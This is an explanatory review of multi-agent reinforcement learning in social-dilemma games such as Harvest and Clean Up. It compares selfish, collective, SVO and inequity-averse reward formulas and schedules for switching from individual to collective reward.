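# Do Early Selfish Incentives Leave Lasting Traces After Agents Switch to Collective Rewards?

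## Selfish and collective rewards in games that tempt agents to defect

Reinforcement learning teaches a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. In the paper's system, which beat the world champions at a five-a-side video game, that function was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that actions that have led to more reward become more likely.

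An agent usually values later rewards less than immediate ones. It learns to maximise the expected sum of γ<sup>t</sup>r<sub>t</sub>, where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, an apple collected a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of an apple collected now. Discounting matters in the games below because they offer an immediate gain that leads to a loss later.

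When several agents share an environment, the designer has to decide whose results count toward each agent's reward. An individual reward depends only on the agent's own results. Researchers call an agent selfish when this is its only reward, but the term describes the feedback, not the agent's motives. A collective reward, or team reward, is the sum or average of all the agents' individual rewards, and every agent receives it. Some designers start with individual rewards and later switch to collective ones, which raises the question of whether the first phase still affects behaviour after the switch.

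### The social dilemma

The question matters most in games where selfish and collective rewards favour different behaviour. Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent on the left.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns a reward of 5 and cooperating earns 4. If the other agent defects, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 0. Each agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two agents who both reason this way get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

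Game theorists name the four payoffs R (reward for mutual cooperation, here 4), P (punishment for mutual defection, 2), T (temptation, 5) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and greed, fear or both give agents a motive to defect. Greed means T > R, so exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it. Fear means P > S, so mutual defection beats being exploited. The table contains both motives, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers matter little, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, preserves the order T > R > P > S, as Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*.

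Collective reward removes the temptation to defect. If both agents receive the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each of them 4, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector and its victim get 2.5 each. An agent therefore gets 4 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting when the other cooperates, and 2.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting when the other defects. Agents with a long history of defecting may not stop at once, or in every situation, because they learn from what they try, and what they try depends on the policy they already have.

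### From one choice to many steps

Modeling cooperation as a single choice between two options oversimplifies it. People who share a fishery make thousands of small decisions, none of which is cooperation or defection by itself. To address this, Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game over many steps in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The labels "cooperate" and "defect" apply to whole policies.

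Researchers have to measure whether a game qualifies as a social dilemma. In Gathering, one of the games Leibo and colleagues built, two agents collect apples on a grid, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no direct reward but leaves more apples for the shooter. Agents trained with plentiful apples seldom fired, while those trained with scarce apples fired often. The researchers treated the first group as cooperators and the second as defectors, paired them in every combination, and averaged the results to get the payoffs R, P, S and T. When these payoffs met the conditions for a social dilemma, the game was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

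In their Gathering experiments, an agent learns whether to attack and how to attack at the same time, and attacking takes skill because the beam has to hit. Larger networks defected more in this game. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by hunting together, so cooperation takes coordination, and larger networks defected less. A period of selfish training may therefore leave an agent with abilities as well as inclinations, and a later observer could easily mistake one for the other. In Gathering, differences in aggression between environments appeared early and mostly lasted to the end of training. However, the reward never changed in those runs, so they show early habits lasting under constant incentives, which is a weaker result than habits surviving a switch.

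The four-cell table can't describe games with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead use a Schelling diagram, which plots what an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other agents that cooperate. Fear then means that defecting earns more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it earns more when many do.

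### Harvest and Clean Up

Two games recur throughout this research. Both take place on a grid, where an agent sees only the part of the map around it and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot grows a new apple at each step with probability 0.05 if three or more apples are nearby, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and zero if there are none. A patch that the agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the game resets. Harvest is a commons dilemma because each agent is tempted to take from a resource that everyone needs. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* compares such problems to sharing fisheries, grazing land, fresh water and irrigation systems.

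The temptation to defect depends on the number of agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on individual reward while adding players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but with five or more the harvest collapsed. In the researchers' explanation, an agent that takes an apple keeps the whole benefit but shares the harm from slower regrowth with everyone, so its share of the harm shrinks as the group grows.

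Selfish training in Harvest can also end in sustainable harvesting. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a sequence from earlier work in which agents first explore, then overharvest until returns crash, and finally learn to remove rivals with a beam so that the few who remain can live off the regrowth. The paper attributes this sustainability to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. If so, the length of the selfish phase matters a good deal, because agents that switch to collective reward during the crash bring greedy harvesting with them, while agents that switch later may also have learned to drive others off.

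In Clean Up, agents pick apples in a field and clean a river elsewhere. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the water. In Hughes and colleagues' version, every round begins just past that point, so no agent earns anything until one of them cleans. Cleaning brings no reward of its own and takes time away from picking apples. This is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives something up to provide a benefit that everyone can use. An agent defects by leaving the cleaning to others, so cooperating requires work rather than the restraint needed in Harvest.

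Agents trained on collective reward earned much higher returns than agents trained on individual reward in both Harvest and Clean Up. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean return of 67 with individual reward and 420 with collective reward in the open-field version of Harvest. In Clean Up, the mean return was 0 with individual reward and 970 with collective reward. No agent in this comparison switched rewards, so the figures show how far apart the two kinds of training can end, and therefore how much an early selfish phase could matter.

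The incentives to defect are less settled than the rules of the games. In SocialJax's open Harvest, an agent did better by cooperating if all its co-players cooperated, and did better by defecting only once some of them defected. Willis and colleagues found that in their version an agent did better by defecting however many others cooperated. The two teams used different maps and drew their cooperators and defectors from different training runs, which may be enough to explain the difference. If a group of selfish agents somehow came to cooperate, they would have a reason to stop in Willis and colleagues' version but not in SocialJax's.

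Current language models still struggle with these games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in versions of Harvest and Clean Up with hidden rules. Five copies of one model played together for five trials on the same map, and each copy saw only its own score and kept notes from one trial to the next. In Clean Up, fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river for nearly every model. In Harvest, every team exhausted the apples before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest, but from the third trial on, almost all their agents had concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because others would strip the patches anyway. When five different models played together, the Claude agent kept cleaning the river even though this reduced its own return, but in Harvest it stopped leaving apples to regrow. Nobody retrained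 the models or changed their reward between trials, so the results are evidence of how strongly these games tempt agents to defect, but they don't test the effect of switching to collective rewards.

### Changing the reward during training

When designers change the reward during training, each agent's reward starts to depend on what the others earn as well as on what it earns itself. The apples, the river and the available actions stay the same, and the agent starts the new phase with the weights it has already learned. The designer can make the change all at once or gradually, and can stop before rewards are fully shared. Designers who start with individual reward do so mainly because it gives each agent a clearer signal about its own actions, which Berner and colleagues found useful for teaching individual skills early on.

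Willis and colleagues made this kind of change in Clean Up, gradually moving seven selfish agents towards a shared reward. In a recording of one run at the end of selfish training, three agents clean the river at the start of the game, leave for the field as soon as apples appear, and return only when the apples stop. After the training with shared reward, one of the three cleans full-time, picking no apples and earning its reward from its share of everyone else's. The agents' behaviour clearly changed, but determining whether any effect of the selfish phase remained requires a comparison with otherwise identical agents that had the same collective training without the selfish phase.

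Such a comparison could have three outcomes. One is that selfish behaviour persists. If every agent has learned to defect, an agent that begins to cooperate alone may gain nothing, even when it shares in the group's results. In Willis and colleagues' version of Clean Up, for example, pollution falls only when at least two agents clean at the same time. In such cases, training gives each agent little incentive to change its behaviour.

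The effects of the early selfish phase may instead fade with further collective training, until the agents no longer differ measurably from the comparison agents. One reason to expect this is that each weight update follows the current reward, so selfish actions that earn less under the collective reward become less likely as the agent tries both them and better alternatives.

Selfish behaviour may instead disappear during collective training and return when conditions change, more strongly or more quickly than in agents that never had a selfish phase. Collective training corrects a policy only in the situations that come up during that training. A group that trains where apples are plentiful gets little practice at sharing when they are scarce, so the network may still hold the response to scarcity that it learned during selfish training.

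## How an agent's own reward is combined with the group's

A learning algorithm maximises one number per agent, so a designer who wants that number to reflect the group's results as well as the agent's own needs a formula that combines everyone's rewards. Researchers call this formula a social preference, a term from the study of human behaviour. The choice of formula determines what changes when a selfish agent moves to a collective reward. Under linear mixing, an apple collected by another agent adds a fixed fraction of what the agent would get for collecting it, while under inequity aversion it can reduce the agent's reward.

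### Linear mixing

The plainest rule lets each agent keep a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. In a group of n agents, agent i learns from the mixed reward

R′<sub>i</sub> = s·R<sub>i</sub> + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) · (sum of the others' rewards)

where R<sub>i</sub> is the reward that the game itself gives the agent. Guo and colleagues, who offer this rule as one option in SocialJax, call s the agent's self-interest. At s = 1 the second term vanishes and the agent is selfish. At s = 1/n the weight on each other agent is (1 − 1/n)/(n − 1). Since 1 − 1/n equals (n − 1)/n, that weight is also 1/n, so every agent receives the average of all the rewards, which is the team reward. If s falls below 1/n, an agent's own apples count for less than anyone else's.

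Under this rule, each agent gives a share 1 − s of the reward it earns to the others, so the mixed rewards sum to the same total as the original ones.

Partial sharing can remove one motive for defecting and leave another. In the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier, a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. With s = 0.75, the defector gets 3.75 and the victim gets 1.25. Greed is no longer a reason to defect, because an agent facing a cooperator gets 4 by cooperating and only 3.75 by defecting. Fear still is, because an agent facing a defector gets 2 by defecting and only 1.25 by cooperating. Each agent therefore does best by matching the other, so two agents with a history of mutual defection would have no reason to change, and neither would two cooperators.

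Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer studied a weighted sum of this kind in 2017 and called agents that learn from it prosocial. They worked with stag hunts, games in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. These games have two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports that Peysakhovich and Lerer proved the prosocial reward makes learners more likely to settle on the better equilibrium. That does not guarantee they will reach it. In a game with two equilibria, the outcome can depend on where learners start, and an earlier selfish phase changes that starting point.

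Guo and colleagues trained groups at five settings between selfish and team reward. They describe each setting by a ratio, the weight on one co-player's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own. The ratio is 0 for selfish agents and 1 for a team reward, whatever the size of the group. The matching value of s does depend on group size: a ratio of 0.5 means s = 2/3 with two agents and s = 0.25 with seven. These are the mean returns:

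| Game | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (team reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In the closed version of Harvest, apples grow in two rooms with one entrance each, so an agent can keep others out. A ratio of 0.25 more than doubled the return there but had almost no effect in the open field, where one greedy agent can reach every patch.

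In Clean Up, by contrast, the best return came at a ratio of 0.5 and was nearly twice the return under team reward, although runs at that ratio varied widely (standard deviation 340). Guo and colleagues point to two known weaknesses of team rewards. When everyone receives the same average, an agent can hardly tell which of its actions contributed to it, and an agent that does nothing still benefits from the others' work. Agents at the best ratio cleaned about as many river tiles as agents on team reward (107 against 110), so the extra apples probably came from better timing or better picking.

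This makes the effects of a switch harder to judge. If a group in Clean Up performs poorly after moving from individual to team reward, the cause may be a weak learning signal rather than its earlier selfish training.

### Social value orientation

Social psychologists describe how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own as an angle, called social value orientation (SVO). McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward for learning agents. They first compute the angle of the division that actually occurred:

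θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

If everyone earns the same, θ is 45°. If an agent earns 6 while the others average 2, θ is about 18°. It is 0° when the agent gets everything and 90° when the others do. Each agent also has a target angle, its SVO, and loses reward in proportion to the distance between the two:

U<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> − w·|θ<sup>SVO</sup> − θ|

The weight w sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards over time before computing θ, because agents rarely earn rewards in the same step.

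The angle depends only on the ratio of the agents' rewards, so two agents are at 45° whether they have one apple each or a hundred each. An agent with a target of 45° therefore loses reward when the division is unequal, but is not penalized when everyone's harvest is equally poor.

A target of 0° is also not quite the same as plain selfishness. The penalty grows whenever the others earn anything, so the agent gains from keeping their rewards low. In the SocialJax game Mushrooms, where some mushrooms reward only the agents that did not eat them, agents with a 0° target had a mean return of 6, while agents on plain individual reward had 232. The two sets of runs may also have differed in other settings, but the gap is a reason not to treat "SVO of 0°" and "s = 1" as the same starting point.

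A simpler version of SVO drops the target and uses the angle to set the weights directly:

U<sub>i</sub> = cos θ · R<sub>i</sub> + sin θ · (mean reward of the others)

Wei and colleagues note that a linear weighting like this covers most of the SVO models in the literature. For two agents it is linear mixing in another notation. Linear mixing weights the two rewards by s and 1 − s, the angle weights them by cos θ and sin θ, and apart from overall scale the two agree when

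tan θ = (1 − s)/s

So 0° corresponds to s = 1, and 45° to s = 0.5, which is the team reward for a pair.

The same equation holds in larger groups, since the second weight applies to the mean of the others' rewards, but the team reward corresponds to a different angle. With five agents, the team reward requires s = 0.2, so tan θ is 4 and θ is about 76°. At 45°, an agent in a group of five still counts its own apple four times as heavily as any one co-player's.

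McKee and colleagues tested the penalty version in Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, a form of Harvest whose apples grow in separate patches. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In some populations, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In others, they drew each agent's target from a bell curve around a chosen mean.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch return | Clean Up return |
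|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The populations at 90° earned high returns but divided them very unequally. On a scale where 1 means that everyone earns the same, they scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Clean Up. Every agent in such a population aims for the others to get everything, which is impossible for all of them at once. Most ended up doing the work while a few ate the apples. The mixed populations around 75° divided their returns far more evenly, scoring 0.76 and 0.87.

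McKee and colleagues attribute this to the variety of targets. Their design can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of the angle, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°.

A closer look at one mixed population in each game showed that agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and stayed farther apart from one another. In Clean Up, they removed more pollution and tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view. Overall, though, agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

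In the training curves of the selfish populations, returns started out negative because untrained agents constantly fired at one another with a beam that fines its target. The selfish agents soon learned to stop firing, although they never learned to cooperate. Any study of early selfishness has to allow for the possibility that a selfish phase also teaches habits that help the group later.

These results are several years old, and SocialJax repeats the experiment with newer algorithms and finer steps. Guo and colleagues report the following mean returns for the penalty version:

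| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open field | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |

Almost all the improvement came above 45°. This is consistent with the weighted version, in which a large group at 45° is still far from a team reward, though the two versions correspond only loosely.

In open Harvest, the 90° agents earned much less than the 420 earned under team reward, and they left more apples on the map (38 against 24). Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may hold back so that others can pick, and the fruit then goes to waste. If cooperation were measured only by the apples left, these agents would rank as more cooperative, even though the group earned less in total. An experimenter looking for leftover selfishness in Harvest therefore needs to measure both the total reward and the apples left.

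### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues took a different model from behavioural economics. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them differently depending on which side they are on. Each agent's utility is

U<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> − (α/(n − 1)) · Σ max(R<sub>j</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>, 0) − (β/(n − 1)) · Σ max(R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>, 0)

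where both sums run over the other agents j. The α term lowers utility when others have more, and the β term lowers it when others have less. Hughes and colleagues compare them, loosely, to envy and guilt.

Two agents are enough to see how this differs from sharing. Suppose the agent is ahead. The α term is then zero, and the rest is R<sub>own</sub> − β(R<sub>own</sub> − R<sub>other</sub>), which rearranges to

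(1 − β)·own + β·other

If the agent is behind, the β term is zero, and R<sub>own</sub> − α(R<sub>other</sub> − R<sub>own</sub>) becomes

(1 + α)·own − α·other

Under inequity aversion, an agent that is ahead gains when the other gains, while one that is behind loses. The weights on an agent's own reward and the other's always add up to 1, as they do in linear mixing, so each case corresponds to some value of s, the weight on its own reward. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which make s 0.95 for an agent that is ahead and 6 for one that is behind. Linear mixing between selfish and team reward never takes s above 1. Inequity aversion therefore moves a trailing agent past pure selfishness, away from collective reward.

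The fining beam in Hughes and colleagues' games illustrates the difference. Firing it takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from an agent it hits. If an agent with 2 points hits a rival with 6, the shooter ends up with 1 point and the rival with −44.

| Reward rule for the shooter | Before firing | After firing |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 1 |
| Team reward | 4 | −21.5 |
| Inequity aversion (α = 5, β = 0.05) | −18 | −1.25 |

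Only the inequity-averse agent benefits. If agents attack each other after switching from selfish reward to inequity aversion, the α term alone could be the cause, so attributing the attacks to their selfish past requires a comparison group.

In a game of many steps the comparison needs a memory. Otherwise an agent that has just eaten an apple would be ahead for a single step and level again on the next. Hughes and colleagues give each agent a running total that fades:

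e<sub>i</sub>(t) = γλ·e<sub>i</sub>(t − 1) + r<sub>i</sub>(t)

Here r<sub>i</sub>(t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. The agent receives its actual reward for the step minus the α and β terms, which are computed from these running totals. Every agent can see all the totals.

The running totals make the preference stronger than it appears from its parameters. An apple enters the agent's own reward once, but it widens the gap between running totals at every later step until it fades. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used totals that keep 97.5 per cent of their value from one step to the next. At that rate, with a discount factor of 0.99, one apple adds about 29 times its value to the gap over time. Even with β at only 0.05, an agent that stays ahead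 of everyone throughout loses about 1.4 in penalties for an apple that earned it 1, so it would do better to stop eating.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and tested aversion to being ahead separately from aversion to being behind. Aversion to being ahead worked well in Clean Up, where two agents in the group consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, but it helped only slightly in Harvest. Aversion to being behind did not help in Clean Up. It greatly improved results in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined those who took too much. However, the group lost a great deal of reward to these fines. When the researchers delayed the inequity signal, the benefit disappeared in both games. They concluded that the preference works by giving quick feedback on actions whose harm comes much later.

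Aversion to earning more than others worked only when most agents in the group shared it, because agents without it could benefit from the others' cleaning without doing any themselves.

### Newer preferences and a comparison on equal terms

Wei and colleagues tried to join altruism and fairness in one formula. Their paper went online in July 2026, but its layout is that of a 2022 conference, so the experiments are probably several years old. For two agents, the utility is

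U = (s·R<sub>own</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − s)·R<sub>other</sub><sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The share s works as before. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, controls the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula reduces to linear mixing. Lower values give more weight to the agent with the smaller return, and as ρ approaches negative infinity, the utility approaches the smaller of the two returns. With s = 0.5, for example, returns of 9 and 1 give a utility of 5 at ρ = 1 but only 4 at ρ = 0.5, while returns of 5 and 5 give 5 in both cases. As long as both returns are positive, the weight on the other agent stays positive, so an agent that is behind has no incentive to reduce its partner's return. The formula also uses expected future returns, whereas Hughes and colleagues used past rewards.

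Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a difficult version of Clean Up, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs. With either selfish or team reward, all ten runs ended with one agent cleaning and the other eating. The new preference produced 0.31 apples per step, compared with 0.18 for team reward, 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for selfish reward.

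A value of 0.3 for s puts more weight on the partner than a team reward does, so this comparison changes altruism and fairness at once. A second set of runs helps to separate them by holding s at 0.3 and lowering ρ, which controls fairness, from 1 to −0.2. This made both the returns and the work more equal, but the total amount of cleaning, which came from altruism, stayed about the same.

In Harvest, the new preference again outperformed team reward, with 0.72 apples per step against 0.58, but this is weak evidence because each method was run with only one random seed. Pairs trained on selfish reward, team reward or inequity aversion all peaked early, then declined as they learned to strip the field. The team-reward pair had never had a selfish phase, so if a group returns to overharvesting after a switch to team reward, the team training itself may be the cause.

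All the preferences described so far require each agent to know what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) removes that requirement. Each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not what they earn. It trains a model to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the model to the others' experience to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates go into the usual preference formulas. The researchers also compared the older preferences, tuning each one on three random seeds and then testing it on eight new ones.

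The table shows group returns and the return of the poorest agent, for five agents in Clean Up and seven in Harvest. "True" means agents saw the others' actual rewards.

| Preference | Clean Up, group | Clean Up, poorest | Harvest, group | Harvest, poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (own reward only) | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Others' average added, true | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Weighted SVO, true | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
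| Inequity aversion, true | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Others' average added, estimated | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

Adding the others' average reward to the agent's own is close to linear mixing. It produced the most apples in Clean Up but left the poorest agent with nothing. The group split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. In Harvest, one agent took about 560 of the group's 657 apples. A formula that only adds up rewards gives the same total however they are distributed, so a group can earn a high return under collective reward even when one agent behaves exactly like a free rider, and that agent may never have been trained on a selfish reward.

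In Harvest, inequity aversion with true rewards had a deeply negative average and varied enormously between runs, because agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Hughes and colleagues' success in that game has not carried over to this larger group. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues found that strong aversion to being ahead made agents stop eating. This is expected from the running totals, in which an agent that has just picked an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for both.

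Their version with estimated rewards corrects for this by adding the future reward that an agent in the other's position could expect. With this correction, the five agents shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and the poorest agent earned 252. The correction helped only when agents could see the whole map. When the researchers limited each agent to a 15-by-15 window, the size McKee and colleagues had used, it made cooperation collapse.

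As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents whose "social" term contained only their own reward. This enlarged the reward without adding information about others. In Harvest these agents earned 302 as a group, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents, and their poorest member did better than the poorest under any real social preference. The size of a reward can therefore change what agents learn even when it measures the same thing. Switching from individual reward to the group average also changes the size of the reward, since an agent in a group of seven then receives only a seventh of each apple it picks. Experiments on such a switch need to separate the effect of size from the effect of sharing.

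### Preferences that stay fixed and preferences that change

Nearly all these studies held the preference fixed throughout training. Hughes and colleagues set α and β in advance, McKee and colleagues assigned each agent its target angle once, and the SocialJax and altruism-and-fairness studies trained a separate group for every setting. Their results show how a preference affects agents trained from scratch, but not what remains of earlier learning after the preference changes.

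Mohamed and colleagues use a setup slightly closer to a switch from selfish to collective rewards. Their reward models need some experience before the estimates are usable, so the social term stays off and the agents are selfish for the first 20,000 of 5 million training steps (0.4 per cent). Agents with access to true rewards skip this phase, but they also use different information, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the phase's effect.

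Timing had a visible effect in Escape Room, another game that Mohamed and colleagues tested. Some agents must pull a lever and lose 1 so that others can leave through a door and earn 10. Without further intervention, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger that reduces the gains of any agent that has been ahead over many episodes. The agents then shared the losses, but the group gave up about a quarter of the best possible return. The ledger worked only because it switched on late, once some agent was already earning a reasonable amount. When it was active from the start, it penalised the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never formed. The initial period without the ledger helped the agents learn to cooperate, and the ledger could then redistribute the gains. The agents already had a social preference during that period, however,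 so this is not a case of selfish training followed by collective training.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are the real exception, because the rule that defined the agents' reward changed while they were learning. The experiments used a population of 50 policies and a separate population of small reward networks, each of which converted the players' recent rewards into an extra reward. In every game, five policies played with the same reward network and learned from their own reward combined with the extra one. The program copied policies that earned more for themselves, but it copied reward networks, with small random changes, according to what the whole group earned.

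Without any social preference, groups in this set-up earned 0 in Clean Up and about 400 in Harvest. With shared, evolving reward networks, they did as well as agents with hand-set inequity aversion. When each agent had its own reward network and met partners at random, the networks evolved to be selfish, and Clean Up returns stayed at the baseline. The successful networks mostly treated other agents' rewards as good in Clean Up, but in Harvest they developed two large weights of opposite sign, somewhat like the way inequity aversion changes sign with rank.

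The policies in these runs were trained under many reward rules before the final one, so they are a natural place to look for traces of earlier rules. Wang and colleagues were studying a different question and did not train fresh agents on the final reward networks for comparison.

Hughes and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think that early behaviour matters. In their analysis, aversion to being ahead can resolve a dilemma when the first behaviour agents learn includes several cooperators, which they take to be true of Clean Up but not of Harvest. Fining can take hold when agents first learn to defect, as in Harvest. The researchers derived this from a simplified model of short-term payoffs and used it to explain their results after the fact, but they did not test it by varying the early behaviour.

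In Clean Up, all agents have nothing while nobody cleans, so there is no inequality to penalise. Selfish training often leaves groups in that state. A switch to inequity aversion would then change no agent's reward until somebody cleaned the river and somebody else ate. Under linear mixing, the first agent to clean would receive a share of every apple the others picked, whereas under inequity aversion it would fall behind them, and cleaning would lower its reward if α, the weight on having less than others, were above zero.

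## Schedules that move from individual to collective reward

A mixing schedule sets the weights of individual and collective reward at each point of training. Under linear mixing, the schedule is a single function, s(t), the share of its own reward that an agent keeps at training step t. A full move from individual to team reward lowers s from 1 to 1/n in a group of n agents. The designer chooses when s starts to fall, how fast it falls and where it stops, and these choices determine how much practice the agents get at behaving selfishly.

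### Switches and ramps

Suppose the change begins at step T, and let u be the fraction of it that is complete, from 0 to 1. The usual schedules are:

| Schedule | s(t) | Five agents, 30% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch | 1 before T, then 1/n | 0.20 (at once) |
| K equal steps | 1 − (1 − 1/n)·⌊Ku⌋/K | 0.80 (with K = 4) |
| Linear ramp | 1 − (1 − 1/n)·u | 0.76 |
| Cosine ramp | 1 − (1 − 1/n)·(1 − cos πu)/2 | 0.84 |

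The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number, so the stepwise schedule holds s constant for a while and then drops it. Willis and colleagues used this kind of schedule to move selfish groups to a shared reward. The cosine ramp changes s slowly at the start and end and fastest in the middle.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) compares a sudden switch with linear and cosine ramps for single robots that learn a basic task first and the full set of requirements later. The researchers expected a sudden switch to destabilise learning by abruptly changing the agent's estimates of future reward, and a very long ramp to waste computation. They thought a fairly quick change might work because the basic reward was one component of the full reward, so the two should push learning in partly the same direction.

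An agent's individual reward is one term in the team's total, but in a social dilemma, actions that raise it often lower the other agents' rewards. Taking the last apple in a Harvest patch adds 1 to the agent's own reward and reduces everyone's future harvest. The argument for a quick change is therefore weakest in the games where leftover selfishness would do the most harm.

A schedule can also gradually add a social reward without removing the individual one. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents for their own apples and for influencing other agents' actions. In one experiment, the weight of the influence bonus rose linearly over 20 to 350 million steps, which sometimes slightly delayed the improvement in returns. The bonus doesn't depend on what the other agents earn, so this schedule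 only resembles a move to collective reward.

### Shares that depend on the partner

Other methods let s vary with the situation instead of following a timetable. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, propose an algorithm, LASE, in which each agent gives away part of its reward at every step. The share that agent i gives to agent j is

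w<sub>ij</sub> = (Q<sub>actual</sub> − Q<sub>expected</sub>) / ((n − 1)·(Q<sub>max</sub> − Q<sub>min</sub>))

Here Q<sub>actual</sub> is agent i's estimate of its own future reward given what everyone just did. Q<sub>expected</sub> is the average of that estimate over everything j might have done, weighted by how likely i thought each action was. Q<sub>max</sub> and Q<sub>min</sub> are the estimates for j's most and least helpful actions. If the share comes out negative, LASE sets it to zero. The agent keeps the rest:

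s<sub>i</sub>(t) = 1 − Σ w<sub>ij</sub>(t)

Suppose one of two agents in Clean Up estimates its future reward at 10 if its partner cleans and 2 if the partner wanders off, and it puts the chance of cleaning at a quarter. Its expected future reward is then 4. If the partner cleans, the agent gives away (10 − 4)/8, or 0.75, of its reward and keeps the remaining quarter. If the partner wanders off, the agent keeps all of its reward.

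Oddly, a perfectly reliable helper receives no gift under this formula, because the actual and expected values are equal when the agent is certain that its partner will clean. Kong and colleagues compare a large gift to the happiness people feel when someone they had thought unkind helps them.

In an analysis of repeated two-player games, LASE pairs settled on full cooperation in stag hunts and cooperated more than half the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The pairs started from random policies, so the result doesn't show whether pairs that had already learned to defect would start cooperating. LASE also has no definite end to its selfish phase, because s can return to 1 whenever a partner fails to cooperate. This makes a before-and-after comparison hard to define.

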